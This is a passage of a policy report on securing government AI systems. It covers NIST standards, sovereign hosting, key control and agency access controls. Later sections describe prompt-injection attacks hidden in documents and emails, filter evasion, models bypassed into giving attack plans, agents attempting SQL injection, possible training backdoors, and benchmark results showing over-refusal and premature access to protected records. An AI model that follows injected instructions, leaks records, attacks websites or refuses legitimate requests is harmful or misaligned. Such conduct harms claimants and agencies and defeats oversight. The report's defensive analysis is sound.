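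The last gap the study identifies is that commercial standards rarely protect well enough against electronic signals leaking from equipment. This gap is smaller for the analyst's department because rules for classified sites often require enough protection.

The Foundation for American Innovation proposes writing an overlay for AI infrastructure, starting from SP 800-53's high baseline. Operators would not have to meet a completely new standard, and an agency's assessors could keep using methods they know.

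### The AI Action Plan and NIST's response

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The passage concerns military and intelligence sites intended to resist the most capable states. The think tank IAPS also recommended, in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, that NIST write such a standard with other departments.

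NIST's main response so far is SP 800-239, the draft by Guo and Tomlinson that describes the three-way trust dilemma. Published on 27 July 2026, it examines how AI data centres differ from scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has an analysis and a control overlay.

Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing environment into four zones. They list threats by type, but most of them bear on one zone more than the others:

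| Zone | Its part in answering the analyst | Threats that bear on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A gateway checks the user, screens the request and chooses a server | Requests that manipulate the model or collect answers to copy it |
| Management | Staff configure the machines and watch for attacks | Malicious firmware, and hijacked management controllers |
| Computing | Accelerators hold the weights and produce the answer | Customers who break out of a virtual machine, and leftover data in memory |
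| Data storage | Disks hold the weights and any documents the model searches | Theft or poisoning of models and data |

The gateway has the most complicated job. It balances the load, counts tokens, limits how fast each user can send requests and filters sensitive content. Some of its tasks, like logging, conflict with end-to-end encryption. However, Guo and Tomlinson allow the gateway to sit in the computing zone, so an operator could put the screening inside the TEE and leave only routing outside.

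Guo and Tomlinson rank tampering with firmware among the most serious threats. Firmware starts before the operating system and has more control over the machine, so malicious code there can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. An attacker who rents a whole server might plant such code to attack the next customer.

A TEE would not stop some of the other threats. An attacker can send requests that take so much computation that the service slows down or stops. Silent data corruption can happen without an attacker, because some faulty chips pass the manufacturer's tests and then occasionally get a calculation wrong without reporting an error. Attestation would still succeed, but the analyst could get a wrong answer. Guo and Tomlinson suggest screening the hardware and adding checks in software. They also count AI agents as potential insiders, because agents act on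 their own inside the system.

### What the draft says about confidential computing

The draft covers hardware protection alongside zero trust, which means continually checking every user, device and program rather than trusting any of them because of their location on the network. Zero trust still needs a way to verify that the machine itself can be trusted.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend a hardware root of trust, a component that nobody can alter and that the rest of the system relies on. One example, the Trusted Platform Module, protects keys and helps verify each piece of software before the next one runs, so a machine with altered startup firmware should fail the check. A server needs this as well as confidential computing, because a secure startup does not stop an administrator from reading memory later, and the reports from a trusted execution environment (TEE) are unreliable if someone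 has corrupted the firmware beneath it.

The draft has only three sentences on confidential computing, which describe it as keeping data encrypted and isolated from the data centre's operators, operating systems and hackers. This overstates the protection that current hardware provides, given the interposer attacks and the unencrypted memory inside NVIDIA's GPUs. The passage also omits the decisions an agency would have to make, such as whether the GPU must sign its own attestation, who may hold the wrapping key and which measurements to approve.

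Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person give final approval before a model goes into production, so that nobody deploys the wrong version by accident. In a confidential system, the key policy is the natural place to require this approval. If two officials must agree before the KMS accepts a new measurement, an unapproved version cannot decrypt the weights, even if an administrator installs it.

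### What the draft leaves out

SP 800-239 gives an analysis and some basic recommendations. It sets no requirements and selects no controls from SP 800-53, so an assessor could not use it to pass or fail a site. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to a related project, although it does describe supply-chain and insider threats. These omissions matter greatly to a developer worried about a host with physical access.

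The draft also does not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for them approve it. The Action Plan's passage was about military and intelligence sites, which NIST cannot bind. However, NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) lists the Defense Department's supercomputing programme among the organisers of a July workshop on the emerging standards.

The draft could still become binding through contracts. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein notes that SP 800-53 became mandatory for many companies through procurement rules and FedRAMP. It expects the finished document to shape federal contracts in a similar way. It adds that the recommendations fall mainly on operators, even though the draft describes security as a responsibility they share with customers and model owners.

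Comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026, and by early December NIST had apparently published neither the comments nor a final version. NIST may next build a control overlay on the draft, as it did for supercomputers after publishing an analysis. Guo and Tomlinson say they intend their draft as the foundation for such guidelines.

The missing subjects have also begun to appear elsewhere. NIST's (2026) workshop programme includes a talk by Tomlinson on a wider framework for AI data centre standards, one by RAND on a standard for SL3, and one on adapting the intelligence community's building rules to AI sites. An agency ordering a building now cannot wait for all of these, but its contract can require the operator to adopt them later.

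### NIST's overlays for "super intelligence"

NIST is writing actual controls in a separate project, which began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed it *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. An executive order of 29 September requires federal departments to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The new name therefore doesn't indicate how capable the systems are, and the project also covers ordinary chatbots. Older documents keep their titles, so anyone searching for the rules will need both names.

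NIST plans COSIS overlays for five uses: adapting and using a language model, using and fine-tuning a predictive model, running one agent, running several agents, and developing models. NIST lists weights among the components that the overlays may address, which would help fill one of the gaps the Foundation for American Innovation identified. None of the five is for a company that only operates the machines, so a contractor hosting someone else's model would have to work out its duties from the overlays for users and developers.

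The work is also at an early stage. NIST's project page lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026, and the outline covers predictive models. In the meantime, an agency using a language model has to choose its own additions to SP 800-53. SC-49 and SC-28(3) would be sensible first choices.

### Two classified clouds announced in 2026

Companies and agencies are building classified AI clouds without waiting for these standards. On 30 June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, announced a cloud it had set up with Amazon. According to NNSA (2026), it is the first cloud with an enterprise-wide authorisation to process Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is a legal category for information about nuclear weapons and materials, with its own rules in addition to the ordinary classification levels. The cloud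 connects the agency's laboratories and factories, and will host its first work for the Genesis Mission, a national programme to apply AI to science.

A month later CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to leading AI developers, announced a partnership with the defence contractor Leidos. CoreWeave plans to run its cloud in data centres accredited as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), the secure sites where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material (CoreWeave, 2026). Customers could train, adapt and run models there, while Leidos would support the accreditation and integrate the system with the agencies' work. The companies say deployment will depend on what agencies need and on federal funding. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, argues that the main constraint on such projects is clearance rather than chip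 supply.

| | NNSA and Amazon | CoreWeave and Leidos |
|---|---|---|
| Status when announced | Authorised | Planned |
| Data | Secret/Restricted Data | Intelligence and defence work in SCIFs |
| Host | Amazon, for NNSA | CoreWeave, with Leidos |
| Confidential computing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Neither announcement shows that confidential computing is part of the design. It may still be, since press releases omit a lot and Amazon's Nitro System already isolates virtual machines from its operators. But both announcements describe security in terms of authorisation, accreditation and control of the site, which protect the government's secrets from outsiders. A developer considering either cloud would need to ask whether the GPUs run in confidential mode, and whether it would be allowed to keep control of the wrapping key once its weights are in the cloud.

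RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites that only run finished models and never train them. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, links that can physically carry data in only one direction. Requests could enter through one diode and answers could leave through another, with mathematically verified rules governing what may cross.

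RAND recommends such sites for national security and emergency response. In 2024 it thought nobody could yet achieve SL5, but it now says engineers could build these sites with proven technology, after detailed design and prototypes. The design is secure partly because it limits connections, lets few people enter and keeps the software fixed. An authorising official who is used to demanding prompt security updates would have to explicitly accept the fixed software.

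### Britain and the European Union

Britain assesses important systems against the Cyber Assessment Framework, published by its National Cyber Security Centre. The framework describes outcomes that an organisation should achieve, such as close control over privileged users, whereas SP 800-53 lists particular controls. At NIST's July workshop, Tom Green of the University of Bristol spoke about adopting the British framework for an AI supercomputer.

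The outcome-based approach may cope better with unfamiliar hardware. An operator could argue that attestation and a confidential GPU achieve the outcome, without waiting for a control that covers them. But the assessor must understand the technology well enough to judge the argument, and two assessors may disagree. The British government also published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025, which the European standards body ETSI turned into a technical specification. The code has a principle on securing infrastructure, but it is much less detailed than the SL5 draft and does not specify how to build a data centre.

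Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The Act does not define "adequate" in technical terms, and it is unclear how a developer would show that it had met this duty in a building that a ministry controls. US authorisation rules have no direct equivalent, because they focus on protecting the agency's data.

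The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It could therefore require the weights of a tax authority's model to be protected, while protection for a defence ministry's system would depend on national rules for classified information and whatever the developer had negotiated.

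## Sovereign hosting: when the developer and the data centre are in different countries

Suppose the analyst's ministry is European, the developer is American, and the ministry runs the servers in its own building. The developer has to trust a foreign state that employs the guards, can have its engineers open a machine, and would be very hard to sue for copying the weights. The ministry worries that the US government could order the developer to hand over data, alter its software or withdraw the model. Either government could also force an end to the contract between the developer and the ministry.

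### What the hardware settles

Confidential computing stops the ministry's administrators from simply copying the weights, and it stops a foreign cloud company's staff from reading the classified report. But a state that physically attacks its own servers may still get the weights, and if the cloud company holds the keys, a court can still order it to decrypt the report.

Some cloud companies already let governments hold the encryption keys to their own data. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud lets customers keep these keys outside Microsoft's systems and revoke access at any time. If the ministry also held the keys to the weights, it would have the access that the developer wants to withhold. A sovereign system therefore needs separate keys, with the ministry controlling those for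 requests, documents and logs, and the developer controlling those for the weights.

Keys don't remove the legal risk. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues take such promises as an admission that technical controls leave customers exposed to US jurisdiction.

A government could also order the developer to secretly build a leak into its next update. The ministry can guard against this by rebuilding each release from audited source code and refusing any it has not approved. But the developer can stop accepting the old loader's measurement, as it should after finding a serious bug, and the ministry must then install the new release or lose access to the model. The contract should guarantee the ministry enough time to examine each new release before the old one stops working.

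### Who can refuse to renew

Google sells a version of its Gemini models that runs on a customer's premises but stays connected to Google. Under Google Cloud's published terms, the customer buys a Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200s in a certified configuration, and a Google technician installs the software. The model runs in confidential virtual machines that must keep proving their state to Google. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it is restored.

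A damaged cable could therefore stop the ministry's model for as long as the repair took. An order telling Google to stop responding would also stop the model within half an hour.

A longer lease would help the ministry. If its servers received a 30-day authorisation and renewed it every day, they could always run for at least 29 days after a cut-off. The developer would lose some ability to stop a server with a vulnerable loader, but a short lease would not protect the weights from theft anyway, because a thief who has copied them needs no renewal. The longer lease helps only if the developer cannot cancel it early or switch the servers off remotely, because the developer's government could order it to do either.

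The parties could also split the wrapping key into three shares, held by the developer, the ministry and an organisation in a third country, with any two enough to reconstruct it. If the US government forbade the developer to cooperate, the ministry could still restart its servers with the third party's help. But those two could also decrypt the weights without the developer's consent, so the developer would need to be very confident that the third party would release its share only to an approved machine. Requiring all three shares would remove that danger, but the developer could then block a restart again.

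Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so the European ministry and the American developer would both rely on certificates from US companies to verify the hardware. The developer may accept this, but the ministry has to consider whether the US government could make a chip maker sign a false report or stop supplying certificates and revocation lists. Google's connected product, for example, uses an Intel attestation service, and the customer needs its own subscription to it. Apple's rule of relying on at least two vendors protects against one stolen signing key, but much less against a government with authority over both vendors. If supply stopped, an air-gapped site that already held the certificates could keep verifying its hardware until its revocation lists expired.

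### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected organisations for cyber defence. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic considered it minor.

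According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working. Foreign and American users all regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Access to Mythos 5 returned less evenly. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of organisations and their foreign employees use it again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the beneficiaries as major US firms and government agencies. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, it was still negotiating with Anthropic over access for other partners, including those abroad. A foreign employee of a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5 before an allied government could.

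Allies had little influence over the decision. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Union had to negotiate with the White House because Anthropic could not restore access by itself. The Next Web lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the bodies cut off, but also says ENISA was still discussing access to Mythos days earlier. ENISA may therefore have lost a promised service rather than a working one. On the day Washington eased the Mythos restrictions, OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

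*Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, concluded that a foreign "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disputed that description because Americans lost access to the models too. It thought foreign nationals were most likely covered as a side effect of using the only legal tool available at short notice. The IAPP may well be right about the motive, but a ministry using the models would still have lost access.

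The immediate damage in Europe was probably small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that comparable models such as GPT-5.5 remained available and that European public administration did not yet depend heavily on American models. A ministry that relied on Fable 5 for its daily work would have fared worse, especially as it could not have known on 12 June how long the suspension would last.

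Weights moved to Europe would still be within American legal reach. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, argues that export controls fit weights better than any other part of an AI service, because the weights are the technology itself. It is far less clear that using a model remotely counts as an export, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. US export law would therefore apply more clearly to a copy in the ministry's building than to the analyst's remote access, although the copy might be harder to switch off. The Commerce Department's letter of 26 June also covered re-exports and transfers within a country, so a ministry might need American permission to move the weights between its own data centres.

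The risk continued after July. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, says the June withdrawal helped turn the US government's voluntary framework for advanced models into what is effectively a licensing system.

### What three sovereign programmes offer

GovInsider's *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI* reports that three public bodies in Singapore, including the government's technology agency GovTech, can use Gemini in on-premises data centres cut off from the public internet. Another of the three, HTX, which develops technology for Singapore's police and other home-security services, said it would adopt the air-gapped cloud in 2025. Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud brings on-premise Gemini AI to Singapore* describes the product as fully managed.

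These sites have no outside connection, so they cannot depend on a constant exchange with Google as the connected version does. Google's white paper on the air-gapped cloud offers customer-managed keys and hardware security modules for customer data, which covers Singapore's files but not Google's weights. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* tells staff to download the software elsewhere, carry it in on a portable drive and compare its SHA-256 or MD5 checksum. SHA-256 is the safer choice, because people can construct two different files with the same MD5 checksum. Either checksum reveals tampering only if it reached the site by a route the attacker did not control.

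A government that wants something smaller can buy Gemini on a single air-gapped server from the cloud company Cirrascale. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, described the server's security in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The weights exist only in volatile memory and disappear when the power goes off. Tampering shuts down the machine and leaves a marker, and the machine then has to go back to a supplier. New versions of the model arrive over a private connection or in a replacement server. A buyer should ask how staff restart the model after an ordinary power cut, and whether they can do so without Google. It should also keep a spare server, since a false tampering alarm could otherwise leave it without a working one.

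The United Arab Emirates became the first partner in OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments that want AI infrastructure in their own countries. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the programme as working "in coordination with the U.S. government". In its security principles, OpenAI says that nobody will gain access to its models without its direct approval. It also promises hardware-backed security and a risk review before each new model is deployed, and says it is working with the US officials who oversee export controls. OpenAI does not specify there who holds the decryption keys, but under the approval rule the host state would have little control over the weights.

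OpenAI's models now run inside the Emirates, but tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reported in August 2026 that the newer GPT-5.6 family was not available under this arrangement, and that authentication and analytics could still take place outside the region. Encrypting the analyst's report would not hide what authentication and analytics records might show, such as who logged in and when. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2025), Kiril Evtimov, technology chief of the Emirati company G42, acknowledged the limits, saying, "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get," and suggested open-source models for some government services.

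Britain has a similar partnership with OpenAI, NVIDIA and the data-centre company Nscale. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* says that its models will run on British computers for specialist uses "where jurisdiction matters". Local machines put the processing under British law, but OpenAI still has to obey American orders about its models. Meinhardt and colleagues similarly conclude that the large US companies' sovereignty products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence.

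### Running an open-weight model instead

The ministry could avoid the argument over keys by using a model whose weights anyone can download. In June 2026 NVIDIA and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, offered US agencies such a system. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* that agencies can run NVIDIA's open Nemotron models on isolated machines, train them on their own data and keep the resulting weights. No developer has to approve the machine or renew a key, although the agency still depends on Palantir's software to manage the system. If a contractor runs the machines, confidential computing is still useful for hiding requests from the contractor.

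A ministry outside the United States can also download open models. Reddie notes that export restrictions have so far not covered them, because nobody can contain them once they are published. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the US framework for advanced models also excludes them.

| Control of | Foreign model under attested key release | Domestic developer's model | Open-weight model run locally |
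|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Foreign developer, unless the host breaks the hardware | Domestic developer | Ministry |
| Data | Ministry, if it holds the data keys and has audited the code | Ministry, on the same conditions | Ministry |
| Updates | Foreign developer, subject to its government | Domestic developer, subject to the ministry's own government | Ministry can adapt its copy, but relies on others for better models |
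| Shut-off | Foreign developer or its government, by refusing renewal | Domestic developer or the ministry's own government | Ministry |

Using a domestic developer keeps disputes within one legal system, but few countries have a developer near the frontier. The Next Web calls France's Mistral the EU's only serious contender. Users in the developer's own country can also lose access, as Americans did in June. All three arrangements also need chips, which are mostly American. Meinhardt and colleagues report that US export controls considerably delayed Kazakhstan's purchase of its first supercomputer.

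The main drawback of open models is that they are weaker than the best closed ones. AI Frontiers puts them only months behind, but Abigail Bradshaw, who heads Australia's signals intelligence agency, told a parliamentary inquiry that Anthropic and OpenAI were "several leagues ahead" of competitors. A lag of a few months could be decisive for a team racing attackers to find software flaws, but would probably matter little when summarising an analyst's report.

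Many of the popular open models are Chinese. Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Running a Chinese model behind an air gap keeps the ministry's requests from reaching China, but the model could still have hidden behaviour planted in training, such as writing subtly unsafe code, so the ministry would have to test it for its own uses.

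### Should frontier weights go abroad at all?

Bradshaw told an Australian inquiry that the agency's access to the most advanced models relied entirely on a digital connection to the United States, and proposed hosting models in Australia for resilience, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026). Chris Crozier, the Defence Department's AI chief, told the same inquiry that the military could not depend on technology based offshore, "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". Local servers would protect against a broken undersea cable, but they would meet Crozier's objection only if they could keep running without renewal by the developer.

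Supporters also expect hosting to give a country bargaining power. Developers are short of computing capacity, and AI Frontiers reports that Anthropic agreed to pay a competitor $1.25 billion a month to rent some. AI Frontiers argues that Washington would have more to lose by cutting Europe off if American companies relied on European data centres and customers. Hosting may also serve American interests, because governments that fear a cut-off have a reason to adopt Chinese open models instead.

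The case against hosting a model abroad starts with the risk that its weights will be stolen. As Just Security explains, an adversary with the weights can run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor. Each site abroad adds another copy to protect, and the host government may be the attacker. Even a friendly host country can later elect a hostile government, which would inherit the building and the servers.

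The two risks also differ in how reversible they are. The US government reversed the June order in less than three weeks, but no developer can recall stolen weights. This favours hosting abroad only models whose theft would do limited harm, and keeping the most dangerous ones at home until hardware can withstand attacks by a hostile state. Host countries would then often get older or weaker models, as happened in the UAE when its local service lacked GPT-5.6.

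A ministry could send its hardest problems to a foreign frontier model and keep an open-weight model on its own machines for work that has to continue during a conflict. Staff would need to practise switching to the local model, perhaps by disconnecting the foreign one for a day and seeing which tasks fail.

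## Fitting access controls and filters to the agency's task

A TEE hides the analyst's report from the host, but it does not stop a colleague from asking the model about other people's files, a document from misleading the model, or the model from giving a wrong answer. All of these can happen inside the protected machine while it runs approved software, so the agency also needs controls suited to its own work.

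FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a think tank's comment to NIST, advises agencies to start from the outcomes they cannot accept and design the system so that those outcomes cannot happen. For three public bodies, that might give:

| | Benefits office | Intelligence agency | Government laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Claimants' incomes, health, addresses and bank details | Reports at several classification levels | Pathogen research, or malware and unpatched software flaws |
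| Likely attacker | A caller posing as a claimant, or a prying caseworker | A cleared colleague with no need to know, or a foreign service that plants a document | An insider, or an intruder with a stolen account |
| Worst outcome | A diverted payment, or an abuser who learns a victim's address | An informant's name reaches the wrong person | Working instructions or malware leave the building |
| Main controls | Identity checks outside the model, human approval of payments | Search limited by clearance, separation by level, review before release | No outside network, confined agents, limits on what leaves |

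### A benefits office answering citizens

The office's assistant can open any claimant's file, but each caller is allowed to see only one. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone without authority can get it to use its own authority for them. For example, a man who says he is a claimant's son and asks for her new address may be the ex-partner she moved to escape.

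*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests how well models handle such requests. It contains 100 office tasks, each in two versions. The user asks for the same thing in both, but a record elsewhere in the system makes the request allowed in one version and forbidden in the other. A model passes a pair only if it completes the allowed task and does no harm in the forbidden one. Opening a protected record without permission counts as harm, even if the model then refuses the request. The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of the pairs.

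Two configurations of Gemini 4 opened protected records too early in about a third of the forbidden cases. Two configurations of GPT-6.2 rarely did so, but they refused 32 to 45% of legitimate requests, which in a benefits office would leave people without money they need. Across all the models, 78% of violations came from opening records too early, and only 9% were wrong decisions by a model that had gathered enough evidence.

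In a separate experiment, Zhao and Lin told four models which checks to make, without revealing the results. The models' success rates rose from 31–86% to 97–100%. That experiment covered only 12 tasks, and the researchers had used trial runs to make the original 100 tasks harder, so neither set of figures can be used to predict the error rate in a real office. Still, a written list of checks for each kind of request is an easy improvement.

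A success rate of 97% would still mean 300 failures in 10,000 requests, so the office should not leave permissions to the model. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends making three checks outside the model before any query runs: whether the user may see this person's records, whether they may see this area of data, and which fields to mask. When a claimant logs in, ordinary software can attach that claimant's identity to every database query. The model then cannot open anyone else's file, however convincing the caller is.

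Official guidance is stricter still about agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent could therefore explain a form but should not change bank details on its own. The guidance also recommends checking permissions at every action instead of once at startup, limiting agents to an approved list of tools, and requiring a person's approval when the stakes are high. For a change of bank details, the agent could prepare the update, and a caseworker could call the claimant on the phone number already on file before approving it.

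A wrong answer about eligibility can leave a family unable to pay its rent. The agencies suggest that agents show where the key parts of an answer came from. The office could have the assistant quote the current rule in each answer and let only caseworkers refuse benefits.

### An analyst searching files at several levels

The defence ministry's analyst might want to query the ministry's whole intelligence library. Some files are Secret and others Top Secret, and many belong to compartments, which are groups of files open only to people who need them for their work. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an Iraq analyst who does not need to read informants' reports on Chinese military technology. This analyst has a clearance and a valid account, so neither attestation nor encryption would block a question about the informants' names.

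The search software divides each file into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then computes an embedding for the question and fetches the passages with the closest embeddings. This comparison does not take permissions into account, so the search can return passages the user is not allowed to read. In tests for *Securing the Agent* (2026), search without permission checks leaked another customer's data in 98 to 100% of attempts.

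Clearance-aware retrieval adds the missing check:

1. When a file enters the library, software labels every passage with the file's classification level and compartments.
2. When the analyst logs in, the ministry's identity system supplies the analyst's current clearance and compartments. The model has no say in this.
3. The database searches only passages at or below the analyst's level, and only those whose compartments the analyst holds.
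4. The model receives the permitted passages and writes the answer.

A simpler design searches everything and then discards what the analyst may not see. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies, cites a test in which this design exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. Checks inside the database eliminated such leaks in the studies it cites. One of these, *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026), used 50,000 documents. According to the survey, its leakage rate fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries, a difference of two leaks that could be chance. The better argument for checking inside the database is that a passage the database never returns cannot reach the model.

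Other systems use an AI model to judge whether a user's role allows them to read a passage. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85% accuracy for this approach, but Liu and colleagues point out that a simple fixed filter did better in the same study. An intelligence agency could not accept an access control that is wrong about one time in seven.

The database check depends on accurate labels. An unlabelled passage should count as the highest level until someone classifies it. The ministry also has to update people's permissions promptly, or an analyst who changes jobs could still search their old compartments.

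### Separate libraries, caches and sessions

The most thorough way to separate work by classification level is to use a different system for each level. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform handled only unclassified work when German described it in April 2026, and Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that ChatGPT was approved in August, also for unclassified work. Compartments within a Top Secret system still need to be separated from each other.

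Ten compartments allow 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of access, so keeping a separate library for each would soon become unmanageable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a compromise that filters most material by label and keeps separate libraries for the restricted class. Separate libraries can also improve searches. When an analyst may see only a small part of a shared index, the software mostly searches passages it cannot return, and may miss relevant ones. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) therefore favours partitions for narrow searches and a shared, filtered index for broad ones.

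Separation is still necessary when a shared index is encrypted. According to *More Than You Expect!* (2026), an observer can infer sensitive subjects from which records appear together in search results, even if the records and their embeddings stay encrypted. Whoever runs a shared index might therefore learn that a routine report and a highly restricted one concern the same operation.

The key-value cache needs the same boundaries, since its timing can reveal how another user's document begins. The serving software should label each stored entry with the level and compartments of the text it came from, and reuse the entry only for sessions with exactly the same label. German reports that secure systems often delete questions and answers when a session ends.

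Some agencies will want the assistant to remember earlier conversations. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, tested a way to do this safely. Each remembered item carries a list of the people present when the system recorded it, and the model receives the item only if everyone in the current conversation is on that list. A summary that combines several items may go only to people on all of their lists. Liu generated 10,000 artificial conversation histories and examined 200,000 of the contexts that the system assembled for the model. None contained a forbidden item, whereas 82% did when the system selected memories by relevance alone. The check also helped the system find permitted memories, because forbidden ones no longer took up space in the results. However, the check works only if the system knows who is present, so an analyst can defeat it by letting an uncleared colleague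 read the screen.

### Moving an answer to a lower level

If an answer draws on one Top Secret report and two Secret ones, the program should mark it Top Secret and add the compartments of all three, even if the text looks harmless. If the analyst then wants to send it to a colleague with only a Secret clearance, someone has to decide whether that is safe.

Software is much better at finding copied text than at finding disclosed facts. Liu and colleagues built a test system with 192 documents. In 64 to 89% of cases, models without protection copied runs of 20 tokens from documents they were not supposed to quote. A filter that removed any matching eight-word sequence reduced this to zero. But an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model.

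A filter like this can catch a pasted paragraph or a forgotten marking, but a trained reviewer has to judge whether the facts can be released at Secret. The analyst can often avoid this review by asking the question again in a Secret session, where the model has access only to Secret files. If that answer is good enough, the analyst doesn't need to move anything down from Top Secret.

Software may also help people apply markings. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a trial that began in October. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model, trained for the task and run locally, beat commercial models by 15 to 20 percentage points. Running the model locally matters because sending a document to a cloud service to check whether it is secret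 may disclose secret information. A person should still approve any marking lower than the sources' markings.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as a single sequence of tokens. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a document, hoping the model will follow them. A medical letter that a fraudster uploads to the benefits office could contain white text on a white background telling the assistant to record the identity check as complete. A foreign intelligence service could plant similar text in a report it expects the ministry to collect.

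FDD notes that the attacker needs no access to government systems. It also cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which says agencies may never be able to eliminate the problem because a language model has no clear boundary between instructions and data.

Published results for filters are probably too optimistic. Liu and colleagues cite one filter that caught every attack in its own test while wrongly flagging 1.5% of harmless inputs. Attackers who knew how a different detector worked got up to about 96% of their malicious documents past it. Only 11 of the 118 studies let the attacker learn from earlier replies and try again. A filter that blocked attempts in English to extract private data still let private data leak in 7.5% of Arabic tests and 17.5% of Swahili ones, so a benefits office should test its filter in every language its claimants use.

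Human review can also fail. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which an outsider emails an employee whose assistant drafts replies. Instructions hidden in the email make the assistant fetch confidential files and encode their contents in an innocent-looking reply. The Microsoft researchers found that this could work even when people reviewed both messages. They propose that the assistant use only documents that everyone in the exchange may read, so that a hijacked assistant could reveal only what the attacker could already see.

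Agencies should expect some injections to succeed and limit the harm they can do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using separate agents for reading and acting. At the benefits office, a model with no tools could read the uploaded letter and fill in a form with fixed fields for income and dates. The payment system would receive only the form. An instruction hidden in the letter might still falsify the income, but it could not order a payment. A caseworker can check the income against tax records.

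### A laboratory studying biological or cyber threats

Researchers at such a laboratory need answers that a public model would refuse to give, so the model's refusals cannot be the main safeguard. Refusals are also unreliable. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that federal investigators developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the models' safeguards. The laboratory has to control who uses the model, for example by giving named staff access to one project at a time and having two managers approve each new user.

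An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. *AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that agents looking for public data apparently tried to hack the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada using SQL injection, which means entering database commands into a website's ordinary input fields. An agent collecting papers on a pathogen might do the same to a journal's website, so the laboratory should keep its own copy of the literature and give the agent no outside connection.

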